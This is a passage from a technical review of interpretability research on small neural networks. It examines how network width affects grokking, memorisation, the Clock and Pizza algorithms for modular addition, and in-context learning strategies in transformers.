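The semi-grokking zone spanned about 1,000 examples at every width, which explains where the drops in accuracy occur. At width 32 it ran from roughly 3,000 to 4,000 examples, so 2,600 examples fell below it and the network only memorised. At width 64 it ran from 2,000 to 3,000, and the same 2,600 examples gave middling accuracy. A dataset of 3,000 was at the lower edge of the zone for width 32, where accuracy fell, but not to zero. With 4,000 examples, networks too narrow to memorise everything already generalised, and for networks wide enough to memorise,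 the dataset exceeded the critical size.

Huang and colleagues then made the rule harder to learn by replacing a + b with (a + b)², which they expected to raise the critical size. They kept 3,000 training pairs, and validation accuracy at width 24 now dropped to zero, as they had predicted. But squaring also makes the answers easier to memorise, because only 57 of the 113 remain possible. A simple entropy calculation gives about 5.8 bits per answer instead of 6.8, so memorising should take about 15% less capacity. That alone would enlarge the pure-memorisation zone, so the result doesn't show which of the two curves moved.

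### Model size in place of training time

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already found that test accuracy jumped as model size increased. They trained transformers of different embedding dimensions on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. Networks in a range of sizes fitted the training examples but failed on the test examples, while larger networks succeeded on both. The paper calls this model-wise grokking because test accuracy lags behind training accuracy as the model grows, much as it does during training in ordinary grokking.

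To explain both, they described training as the growth of several patterns. At time t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

where γ_i is the highest probability it can reach, α_i its learning speed and b_i the midpoint of its growth. Grokking results when a fast pattern generalises badly and a slower one, which training ultimately prefers, generalises well. A third pattern can be both quick to learn and correct on new examples, such as "zero divided by anything is zero". If this pattern covers more of the data, the early bump in test accuracy grows and the curve turns into double descent.

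Davies and colleagues propose that model size can act like training time, t. But their experiment does not show that size changes the final balance between patterns. If larger networks simply need fewer steps, comparing sizes after 400,000 steps is much like comparing one network at several points in training, and the smaller networks might have generalised later. They also did not examine which circuits had formed inside the networks.

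### Adding answers that can only be memorised

Language models have to store many facts while they learn general rules. Huang and colleagues imitated this by mixing 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. The models ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. Width 64 had been enough for addition alone. With subtraction mixed in, validation accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the models were about 1,570 times larger.

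They suggest that the network can't drop its memorising circuit because the random answers follow no rule that it could learn instead, so only a model with a great deal of spare storage would also have room for a generalising circuit for addition. They also tested splitting each feed-forward layer (the layer of neurons that follows attention) into two parts, one for addition and one for subtraction. Models then generalised at much smaller sizes.

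Limited storage probably doesn't explain such a high threshold. The largest mixture had 9,000 answers, which contain about 61,000 bits. At the rate Song and Ye measured for their own small transformers, about 78,000 parameters could store them. A transformer with eight layers of width 1,024 usually has about 100 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many. If storage were the limit, doubling the number of random answers should also have raised the threshold, but Huang and colleagues found that it made little difference.

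Interference fits these results better. When both tasks update the same neurons, learning the random answers may keep disrupting a partly formed circuit for addition, and using separate neurons would prevent that. The experiment can't isolate the effect of width, because depth changed too. The published accuracies are also the best of three runs, so they show what a model of each size can learn rather than what it usually learns. The factor of 1,570 is close to the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the sweep, by the usual parameter count, so the threshold seems to lie near the top of the range.

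### What a memorising network stores

Accuracy cannot show what a network has learned instead of a rule. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied this directly in a larger version of the compressing network in which Chen and colleagues found pentagons and hexagons. Each input has 10,000 features, and each feature is zero 99.9% of the time. A network can represent more features than it has hidden dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

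With two hidden dimensions, the results fit on a flat plot. In networks trained on small datasets, the features pointed in no obvious pattern, but the compressed training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. With large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. The network therefore used its directions for examples when it memorised and for features when it generalised.

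Henighan and colleagues put a number on this. For a training example whose compressed vector is h_i, they calculated

squared length of h_i / Σ_j (component of h_j along the direction of h_i)²

which measures how much of the hidden space the example has to itself. If T examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each scores 2/T, so five examples score 0.4 each. Networks trained on small datasets matched this formula. The same calculation for features gave small values on small datasets and five large values on large ones. Test loss peaked between the two, which is double descent as the dataset grows.

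They also varied the number of hidden dimensions together with the number of examples, and found regions where a wider network had a higher test loss. But they reported only the loss for these wider networks. They showed the change from representing examples to representing features at a width of two, as the dataset grew, so the evidence that width can cause the same change is indirect.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that changing the weight decay did not affect the dataset size at which networks switch to representing features. Networks with very different feature frequencies all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, which takes about 10,000 examples if each feature is present in one input in a thousand. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

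Trained networks can switch from memorising to learning features at a much smaller dataset size than the one at which features start to give the lower training loss. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), networks trained with a wider choice of learning rates could find memorising solutions that fitted the training data best up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond about 1,000 examples, these solutions increasingly stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The original networks had learned features from about 10,000 examples onwards, so they had missed a memorising solution with a lower loss across a fiftyfold range of dataset sizes.

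### Newer sweeps

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, passed the input of a two-layer ReLU network through a bottleneck of d numbers. They trained the network on modular addition for up to 50,000 steps, with three seeds for each d.

| Bottleneck d | Outcome | Median delay between memorising and generalising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Does not fit the training data | – |
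| 4 and 8 | Memorises only | – |
| 16 | Groks | 15,000 steps |
| 32 | Groks | 7,250 steps |
| 64 | Groks | 5,500 steps |
| 128 | Groks | 5,250 steps |

The trigonometric circuit may explain the difference in generalisation between bottleneck widths of 8 and 16. Each frequency needs two dimensions, so a bottleneck of 8 has room for only four frequencies unless they share dimensions, compared with the five in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A narrow bottleneck would then leave little spare room for the generalising circuit, while memorisation doesn't depend on representing particular frequencies. However, Kam and colleagues did not check their networks for these frequencies, and the networks with widths of 4 and 8 might have generalised with longer training.

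Extra neurons do not always increase capacity. Kam and colleagues proved that if each neuron raises its input to a fixed power k, and the input numbers are represented as points on a circle, the network can produce only combinations of k + 1 functions, however wide it is. The network learned targets within that set without a delay, but could not fit its training data when the target was outside it. This rule predicted the outcome of 584 of 585 runs.

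*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that width had a small effect on learning time in ReLU networks with two hidden layers. It tested only widths of 128, 256 and 512, mostly with one seed per setting. Its smallest training sets had 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800 for addition modulo 113, but Huang and colleagues' transformers of width 64 were already generalising with 3,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the critical dataset size changes with width.

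In other experiments, larger models generalised worse. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four questions that combine 5 and 7. A model of width 14, with 1,460 parameters, answered all four held-out questions correctly. Models of width 28 and 56, and one with 10.6 million parameters, learned every training question but got all four held-out questions wrong. Only the smallest model failed to memorise a list of 50 capital cities. When trained on the arithmetic and the capitals together, no model got the four held-out questions right.

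This looks like the left side of Huang and colleagues' diagram, where a network moves from progression to pure memorisation as it gets wider. With only 196 training questions, the data may be below the critical size at any width. But four questions are very few, and Barron and White did not add to that number by asking each one ten times. They chose width 14 because it was the smallest that could learn the arithmetic, and they reported each model's best checkpoint. On questions with numbers up to 19, the width-14 model got no additions and fewer than 5% of subtractions right, so it had not learned a general rule for arithmetic.

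In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on facts from a knowledge graph and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. After long training, test loss was lowest at a middle model size and rose again for larger models, while training loss kept falling with size. Larger models could match the best test loss if training stopped earlier, so the harm came from size combined with long training. Long training has the opposite effect on modular addition with weight decay, where it allows wide networks to generalise.

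Wang and colleagues estimated that a model of the best size handles at most 0.008 bits of reasoning-related information per parameter. That is about 1/450 of the storage capacity per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings. The two figures measure different kinds of information, but a gap this large makes it implausible that the models reason only because they have run out of storage.

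Storage capacity did seem to matter in Morris and colleagues' own experiments on text. Their models memorised until the dataset contained more bits than they could store. Double descent began at that point, and the models stored less about individual samples and learned more general patterns. A larger model needs more text to reach this point, whereas Huang and colleagues' wider networks needed fewer sums to generalise. The two results concern different curves in the diagram, since Morris and colleagues located the limit of memorisation, which rises with model size, and Huang and colleagues' result is about the critical dataset size, which fell with width in their experiments.

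However, storage alone can't determine Huang and colleagues' boundary between progression and grokking. According to their diagram, Song and Ye's transformers, which had storage to spare, should have memorised first, but the transformers generalised at once. Learning speed probably matters too.

### Measuring efficiency at each width

Huang and colleagues interpret the falling critical size as a change in the relative efficiency of two circuits, but they did not measure either circuit's efficiency. They inferred which circuit a network was using from its validation accuracy, "for simplicity", even though a method for identifying the trigonometric circuit was available. They published parameter norms only for whole networks, and only at widths 8 and 64. In another version of the paper, they describe an "interplay between memorization and generalization" instead of competing circuits, and that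 description is closer to what the experiments establish.

At least two other explanations could account for the same curve. Wider networks may be more likely to find a good generalising circuit from a random start, even if the best circuit available to them is no more efficient than in narrower networks. The semi-grokking zone could then be a range of dataset sizes over which more and more seeds succeed. Alternatively, wider networks may only learn faster, and narrow ones might have generalised from 3,000 examples with more training.

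Wider networks generalise faster, but this effect seems too small to explain the whole difference. In the fit from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, cutting the data from 4,000 examples to 3,000 multiplies the time to generalise by 1.8, while doubling the width divides it by only 1.2. But that fit covers wider networks of another type, and speed could matter more in narrow ones, since widening the bottleneck from 16 to 32 halved the delay in Kam and colleagues' sweep.

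Researchers could settle the question by repeating Varma and colleagues' measurement of each circuit alone at several widths. At each width, they would compare the parameter norms of networks that only memorise and networks that only generalise, at equal logits, to find the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The memorising networks would need random answers that are the same for a + b and b + a, as in Huang and colleagues' memorisation experiment.

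The simplified formula gives the critical size as P_G²/c, so a fall from 4,000 to 3,000 means that this ratio drops by a quarter. A wider network can probably memorise with a somewhat smaller norm, which would lower c. If c fell by 10%, the generalising circuit's squared norm would have to fall by about a third. If the measured norms changed in this way, efficiency could explain Huang and colleagues' result. If the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient stayed the same, the result would have to depend on how easily or how quickly training finds the generalising circuit.

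A second test would repeat the original ungrokking experiment at every width. The difficulty of finding a generalising circuit would matter much less here, because the networks start out having already learned the rule. If the dataset size at which they lose it still fell as width increased, that would be good evidence for efficiency.

Both tests should include widths above 100, the largest that Huang and colleagues tested. Transformers commonly have four hidden neurons per unit of width. If Morwani and colleagues' threshold of 448 hidden neurons carries over to transformers with this design, an efficiency-based critical size should stop falling at a width of about 112.

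## Experiments in which width changes the algorithm but not the accuracy

Zhong and colleagues found that wider transformers tend to learn the Pizza rather than the Clock, two methods for modular addition. Both methods generalise, so validation accuracy doesn't reveal which one a network has learned, as it did for the circuits Huang and colleagues studied. This is the clearest proposed case of width changing the algorithm but not the accuracy, although other researchers deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms.

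### Adding by averaging

Both methods start from the same two points on a circle, at angles wa and wb. To add the angles, the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other. Attention makes this possible, because it multiplies a vector by a weight that depends on the input. The Pizza needs no such multiplication. It takes the point halfway between the two:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

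The second bracketed part is a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different answers divide the disc into thin slices, and the network has to compute which slice contains the midpoint.

The direction is at half the angle the network needs, and the midpoint can lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

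|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t)

with an error of at most about 0.17. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The last step is the same as in the Clock, and the logits for a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks all the logits when a and b are nearly opposite each other, but it never changes which answer scores highest.

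With p = 59 and k = 1, each unit is 6.1° of the circle. For 1 + 30, the points are at 6.1° and 183.1°, and their midpoint is 0.027 from the centre. For 15 + 16, which has the same answer, the midpoint is on the same line through the centre but 0.999 away from it. The Clock gives the right answer a margin of 0.0057 over its nearest rival in both cases. The Pizza gives nearly the same margin for 15 + 16 but only 0.00015 for 1 + 30, so a little noise elsewhere in the network could change that answer.

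A second frequency helps because the pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency differ from those that are nearly opposite at the other. The correct answer's logits for three pairs that add up to 31 are as follows.

| Pair | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 + 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 + 23 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 30 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

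Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles in their Pizza network that work best for the pairs on which the main circles are weakest. These extra circles contributed little to the finished network. Its three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra ones alone reached 16.7%. The researchers suspect that the extra circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

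### Telling the two apart

The two reference networks were one-layer transformers of width 128. One had ordinary attention. The other had every attention weight fixed at 1, so its attention could only add up information from the two inputs.

They then kept a single circle of each network's embedding and removed the rest. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained over 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. In the ordinary network, accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

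A fit of 75% for the wrong formula shows how similar the two sets of logits are. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the terms of either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other formula's logits. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence for the Clock unless the Pizza formula fits clearly worse.

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. For each of 100 random triples (a, b, c), they computed the gradient of c's logit with respect to each embedding and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, then averaged the results. In the Pizza, the logit depends on the embeddings only through their average, so the gradients are identical and the similarity is 1. In the Clock, the gradients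 point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b:

average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference / standard deviation among all pairs

If the difference completely determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, the numerator is zero. A value near 1 means knowing the difference hardly helps predict the logit.

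| Reference network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The ordinary network's 33% is far from the Pizza's value but also noticeably above the average of zero expected for a pure Clock. When the measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

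### The sweep over width and attention

To move gradually between the two designs, they replaced each attention weight with

α × (learned weight) + (1 − α) × 1

where α is the attention rate. At α = 1 attention works normally, and at α = 0 every weight is fixed at 1. They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for p = 59, for 20,000 epochs, and kept only the runs that answered all the remaining pairs correctly. In one set of runs the width stayed at 128 while α varied from 0 to 1. In another, the width also varied, from 32 to 512.

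At width 128, networks with a low attention rate were mostly Pizzas and those with a high rate were mostly Clocks. When width also varied, an almost straight boundary separated the two groups, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. So at some attention rates, widening the network is enough to move it from the Clock side of the boundary to the Pizza side.

This trend suggests that even a transformer with ordinary attention should learn the Pizza algorithm if it is wide enough. Zhong and colleagues tried width 1,024 and, after several attempts, obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. This is the closest they came to making an unmodified transformer switch algorithms by changing its width, but a single selected run doesn't show how common such networks are.

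The proposed explanation is that widening the network strengthens the linear layers relative to attention, because each attention head produces only one weight per pair of tokens at any width. The sweep can't show whether the embedding, the attention heads or the hidden layer matters, because all three grew in proportion. Varying the hidden layer and the embedding separately would help to answer that.

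Circuit efficiency is another possible explanation. Wider networks would favour the Pizza if extra width reduced the Pizza's required parameter norm more than the Clock's. Testing this would require comparing the norms of Clock and Pizza networks at several widths, with logits held equal.

The measures changed gradually near the boundary, which suggests that some networks are hybrids. Zhong and colleagues point out that a network could use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Theorem D.4 of Varma and colleagues allows such a mixture if the two circuits are about equally efficient and κ is below 2. The balance can also shift during training, as in one network with ordinary attention where a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

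### Runs outside the comparison

The comparison leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Both methods need circular embeddings, so the researchers measured how closely the four main components of each embedding matched single cosine waves, and kept networks that scored at least 99.5%. The share that passed was 34.31% for one-layer transformers, 9.95% for two layers, 11.55% for three and 6.08% for four.

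Some embeddings in the rejected networks formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these algorithms for later work. The boundary describes only about a third of the one-layer networks, and plots that include the rest are noisier. If width affects which networks pass the filter, the filter could have shifted the apparent boundary.

Within the circular group, the result did not depend on one particular design. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, produced similar boundaries. Using separate embeddings for the two inputs or adding an equals sign to the question gave much the same result, though those two experiments did not use the circularity filter.

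### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks all carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

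A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. But a neuron that follows a wave of one frequency is active for numbers close together on that frequency's circle. The paper calls such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these groups, and several frequencies together leave only one answer. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza both narrow down the answer like this, but in different ways.

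The main evidence is that the input to most first-layer neurons closely follows the form

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

where φ_a and φ_b are shifts, or phases, specific to the neuron. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and found that accuracy stayed at 100% across a broad range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. In transformers with several layers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b. For modulus 66, which does have smaller factors, every architecture preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

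These results are strong evidence that the networks have something important in common, but the differences between them could still matter, because an abstract description leaves out details by design.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenge the distinction more directly, by examining what reaches the first layer of neurons after attention. They group together all neurons that use the same frequency. If each neuron in a group has equal phases for a and b, everything the group receives depends on just two numbers:

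cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb)

These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the group needs four numbers, which trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A pure Clock's neurons would instead receive a point on a circle, and the point's position would depend only on a + b.

This derivation assumes that neurons receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, so ruling out the Clock also requires measurements. In the published Clock and Pizza networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variance within a frequency group, which fits a disc. In a simpler network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four directions each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

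The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four types, including transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention, and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. A statistic that is zero for identical distributions was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, but 0.17 to 0.21 between either transformer and the side-by-side network. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted the holes in each layer's representation, using 100 seeds for each architecture and depth. The first-layer representations were mostly discs in both transformers, and the shapes changed in nearly the same way across later layers.

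If these measurements are representative, the network that had been the standard example of the Clock algorithm is closer to the Pizza algorithm at this stage of its computation.

### What the two measures pick up

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated distance irrelevance, as well as gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c. Networks that add the embeddings were at one extreme and the side-by-side networks at the other. Transformers with ordinary attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped with those that had fixed attention. The researchers conclude that the measures mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal, and that neither can always separate the two kinds of transformer.

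The side-by-side networks have high distance irrelevance but no attention, so a high value does not prove that a network uses attention to multiply. Sager and colleagues also found values between 0.97 and 0.99 in ReLU networks without attention that received the two inputs side by side. They could rule out the Pizza for those networks, but that doesn't establish that the networks use the transformer's Clock.

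The two transformers still look different under the recalculated measures. The statistic that compares their distributions was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, where the two most different architectures scored 1.35. The paper's table labels 0.78 a very strong difference, yet its text describes the transformers as very close under all the metrics. Because the distributions overlap, one measurement can't always classify a single network, but the two groups can still have different distributions.

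A finding in the paper's appendix may explain the remaining difference. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons receive the usual sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, mixed with a second-order wave that involves a + b, which is the kind of term the Clock needs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret attention as an extra source of nonlinearity that is too weak to turn every neuron into a Clock neuron. Ordinary attention would then add a small Clock-like contribution to a mostly Pizza-like circuit.

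### What survives of the width result

Neither reply repeated the sweep over width. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues kept the embedding at 128 dimensions and compared only attention rates of 0 and 1. They also used much weaker weight decay than the original experiment, though this can't explain the disc they found in the published Clock. Neither reply therefore refutes the finding that the two measures change as transformers get wider, but the evidence for it comes from one set of experiments and from the one-third of networks that had circular embeddings.

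If the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms, widening a transformer near the boundary between them replaces one with the other. Another interpretation is that they share a circuit, which widening leaves in place while weakening only the small contribution from multiplication. Both interpretations predict the same trend in gradient symmetricity and no change in accuracy.

Another weakness of distance irrelevance as evidence is that it could change because a model uses different frequencies. A pair that is weak at one frequency can be strong at another, as with k = 1 and k = 2 in the table of sums to 31, so a Pizza with well-matched frequencies would have logits that depend less on distance. Different frequencies can't fully explain the reference Clock's result, because its accuracy did not depend on distance even when only one circle remained. Repeating that single-circle test at each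 width would show whether this is also true along the boundary.

The switch does not change accuracy. Its effect on loss is less certain, because Zhong and colleagues selected networks by accuracy alone. A Pizza network should have a higher loss on nearly opposite pairs unless its other frequencies compensate. The difference could be tiny, since one Pizza network without attention had a loss of only 0.0000006.

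### Gradual changes in other networks

In other experiments, width changed how networks carried out an algorithm but not the algorithm itself. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each type at each of four hidden-layer sizes, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and kept those with essentially perfect accuracy. In narrow networks, some neurons responded weakly to a second frequency as well as their main one. As width grew, these second frequencies faded and a single wave described each neuron more closely.

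In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. The input weights resembled square waves, which jump between a high and a low value instead of curving smoothly like a cosine, and the resemblance became closer as the hidden layer grew towards 512 neurons. At every width that reached high accuracy, from 96 neurons up, the output weights of neurons that followed clear waves had a phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. The networks therefore kept the same rule for combining the two inputs while the shape of the weights changed.

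Accuracy alone doesn't explain why wide networks prefer square waves. Swaroop built networks by hand with either kind of input weight and smooth output weights:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy with cosine inputs | Accuracy with square-wave inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100.0% |

The advantage of square waves almost disappears at 512 neurons, yet trained networks of that size have the squarest weights. Something other than accuracy, perhaps a larger margin, must favour square waves at that width.

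Width can also change how many neurons a circuit uses. With ordinary training, the circuit that Sager and colleagues measured had 154 effective neurons at width 256 and about 332 at width 2,048, so its share of the layer fell from 60% to 16%.

A counting task shows a clearer contrast between algorithms. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer transformers to report how often each symbol in a sequence occurs, so that A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. They identified two methods. In relation-based counting, attention compares each symbol with all the others, and a single hidden neuron can read off the result. In inventory-based counting, the hidden layer has a neuron for every symbol in the alphabet, counts them all and selects the relevant count.

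Which method a network can use depends on its design as well as its size. With 32 possible symbols, transformers with an extra start-of-sequence token could count almost perfectly with one hidden neuron if the embedding had more than 32 dimensions. Without that token, transformers with standard softmax attention approached 100% accuracy only when both the embedding and the hidden layer were larger than 32. The attention weights in such a network always sum to 1, which hides the number of matches, so the network has to use the inventory method.

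This shows that width can determine which algorithms are possible. In the networks without a start token, however, accuracy rises once the inventory method becomes available, so width affects both the algorithm and the accuracy. Networks with a start token can already count with one hidden neuron. They may gain a second accurate method as their hidden layer grows past 32 neurons, and could then switch methods without a change in accuracy.

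### When two circuits count as different

Whether two networks in these comparisons count as running different algorithms depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. At the coarsest level, every network with perfect accuracy computes a + b modulo p, so no switch is possible. At the finest level, different random seeds give different weights, so every new training run looks like a switch. The Clock and the Pizza differ at an intermediate level, in the formula they use for one frequency. McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, and at that level the two are the same.

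Networks can share an overall strategy and still differ greatly. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. Both kinds of network fit the approximate-coset account, but the researchers do not know what causes the change and leave open whether the networks learn something significantly different.

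An unsuitable measurement can also make identical algorithms look different. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern, while those trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this contrast to the choice of basis, the order in which the analysis arranges the numbers. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 5 with base 2, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which leaves remainder 2. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the two kinds of network no longer appear to use different algorithms.

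To claim that width causes a mechanism switch, researchers have to settle on one level of description before they compare the networks. That description should also make a prediction they can test by intervening. The formulas for the Clock and the Pizza meet this standard because they predict different errors when only one circle remains.

A study of width could use the variation between random seeds as a baseline. When Sager and colleagues compared training methods, the logits of networks trained the same way from different seeds had a correlation of 0.446. Across three methods, including their standard one, the correlations ranged from 0.427 to 0.467, so changing the method made the logits no more different than changing the seed did. If the logits of networks of widths 64 and 512 differ no more than those of two networks of width 64 with different seeds, there is no evidence in the logits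 that width changed the algorithm. If they differ much more, an intervention can test whether the difference affects how the networks compute the answer.

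## Experiments on memorising and generalising strategies in sequence models

A network trained on modular addition always performs the same task, but language models often have to infer the task from their input, such as a prompt containing a few examples of a pattern to continue. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to its input (the context) without changing its parameters. They study it by training small transformers on sequences from many related tasks, without labels showing which task produced each sequence.

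In most of these experiments, the model is given new sequences throughout training, so memorising individual sequences helps it little. It can instead memorise the set of tasks.

### Drawing balls from urns

The simplest setting in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, uses urns of coloured balls. Each urn has its own proportions of m colours. For every training sequence, the experimenters pick one of D urns at random and draw balls from it, putting each ball back. The transformer has to predict the next colour.

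The memorising predictor assumes that the sequence came from one of the D training urns. It works out how probable each urn is given the balls so far, then averages the urns' proportions using those probabilities as weights. The generalising predictor assumes that the urn could have any proportions, all equally likely in advance. If n_k of the first C balls had colour k, it gives that colour a probability of

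(n_k + 1) / (C + m)

Suppose one training urn has 80% red balls and another has 30%, with the rest blue. After two reds and a blue, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the first urn and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for the second. The probability that the balls came from the first urn is therefore 0.67, and the memorising predictor gives a probability of 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.64 that the next ball is red.

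| Balls so far | Memorising predictor, chance of red | Generalising predictor, chance of red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 0.30 | 0.50 |

After ten balls, the memorising predictor identifies the first urn and gives almost exactly the right answer. The last row shows what a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls might produce. The memorising predictor misidentifies it as the second training urn and gets the proportions badly wrong.

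On the training urns, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average loss because its assumption about where the sequences come from is true. A model that generalises therefore has a higher training loss. In modular addition, however, generalising need not raise the training loss, since memorising and generalising circuits can both bring it close to zero.

### Which predictor a transformer resembles

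Wurgaft and colleagues also used linear regression and classification settings. In linear regression, each task is a hidden linear function, and the context lists inputs with their noisy outputs. The memorising predictor averages the training functions, weighted by how well each fits the context, while the generalising predictor fits a new function by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. In classification, the context lists labelled items, and the model has to label a noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor recalls the label from training, while the generalising predictor copies it from similar items in the context.

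The researchers trained transformers with an embedding dimension of 64 on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They compared each model's predictions (h) with those of the generalising predictor (G) and the memorising predictor (M), using

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The result is 0 for a model that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for a model that matches the memorising one.

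In all three settings, models trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and models trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first came close to the generalising predictor and later drifted towards the memorising one. This transient generalisation is the reverse of grokking. Loss on the training tasks keeps improving during the drift, so the harm is visible only when the models are tested on new tasks.

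The relative distance can be misleading when used alone. In some regression runs with 256 or 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both predictors but approached the memorising one faster. The relative distance therefore rose even though the transformer was still getting better at imitating the generalising predictor.

### Loss against complexity

To explain these patterns, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

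η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities in bits. The model's predicted output is a mixture that gives weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) to the memorising predictor and the rest to the generalising one. The formula resembles the free-energy comparison, but its complexity term describes a compressed computer program instead of a region of the network's parameters.

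The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code together with any data it needs. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity, K_M, grows with the number of tasks.

The formula has three free parameters. γ sets how strongly the difference in loss counts, α sets how quickly further training yields diminishing returns, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor wins. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity. The switch comes when η = 0, at

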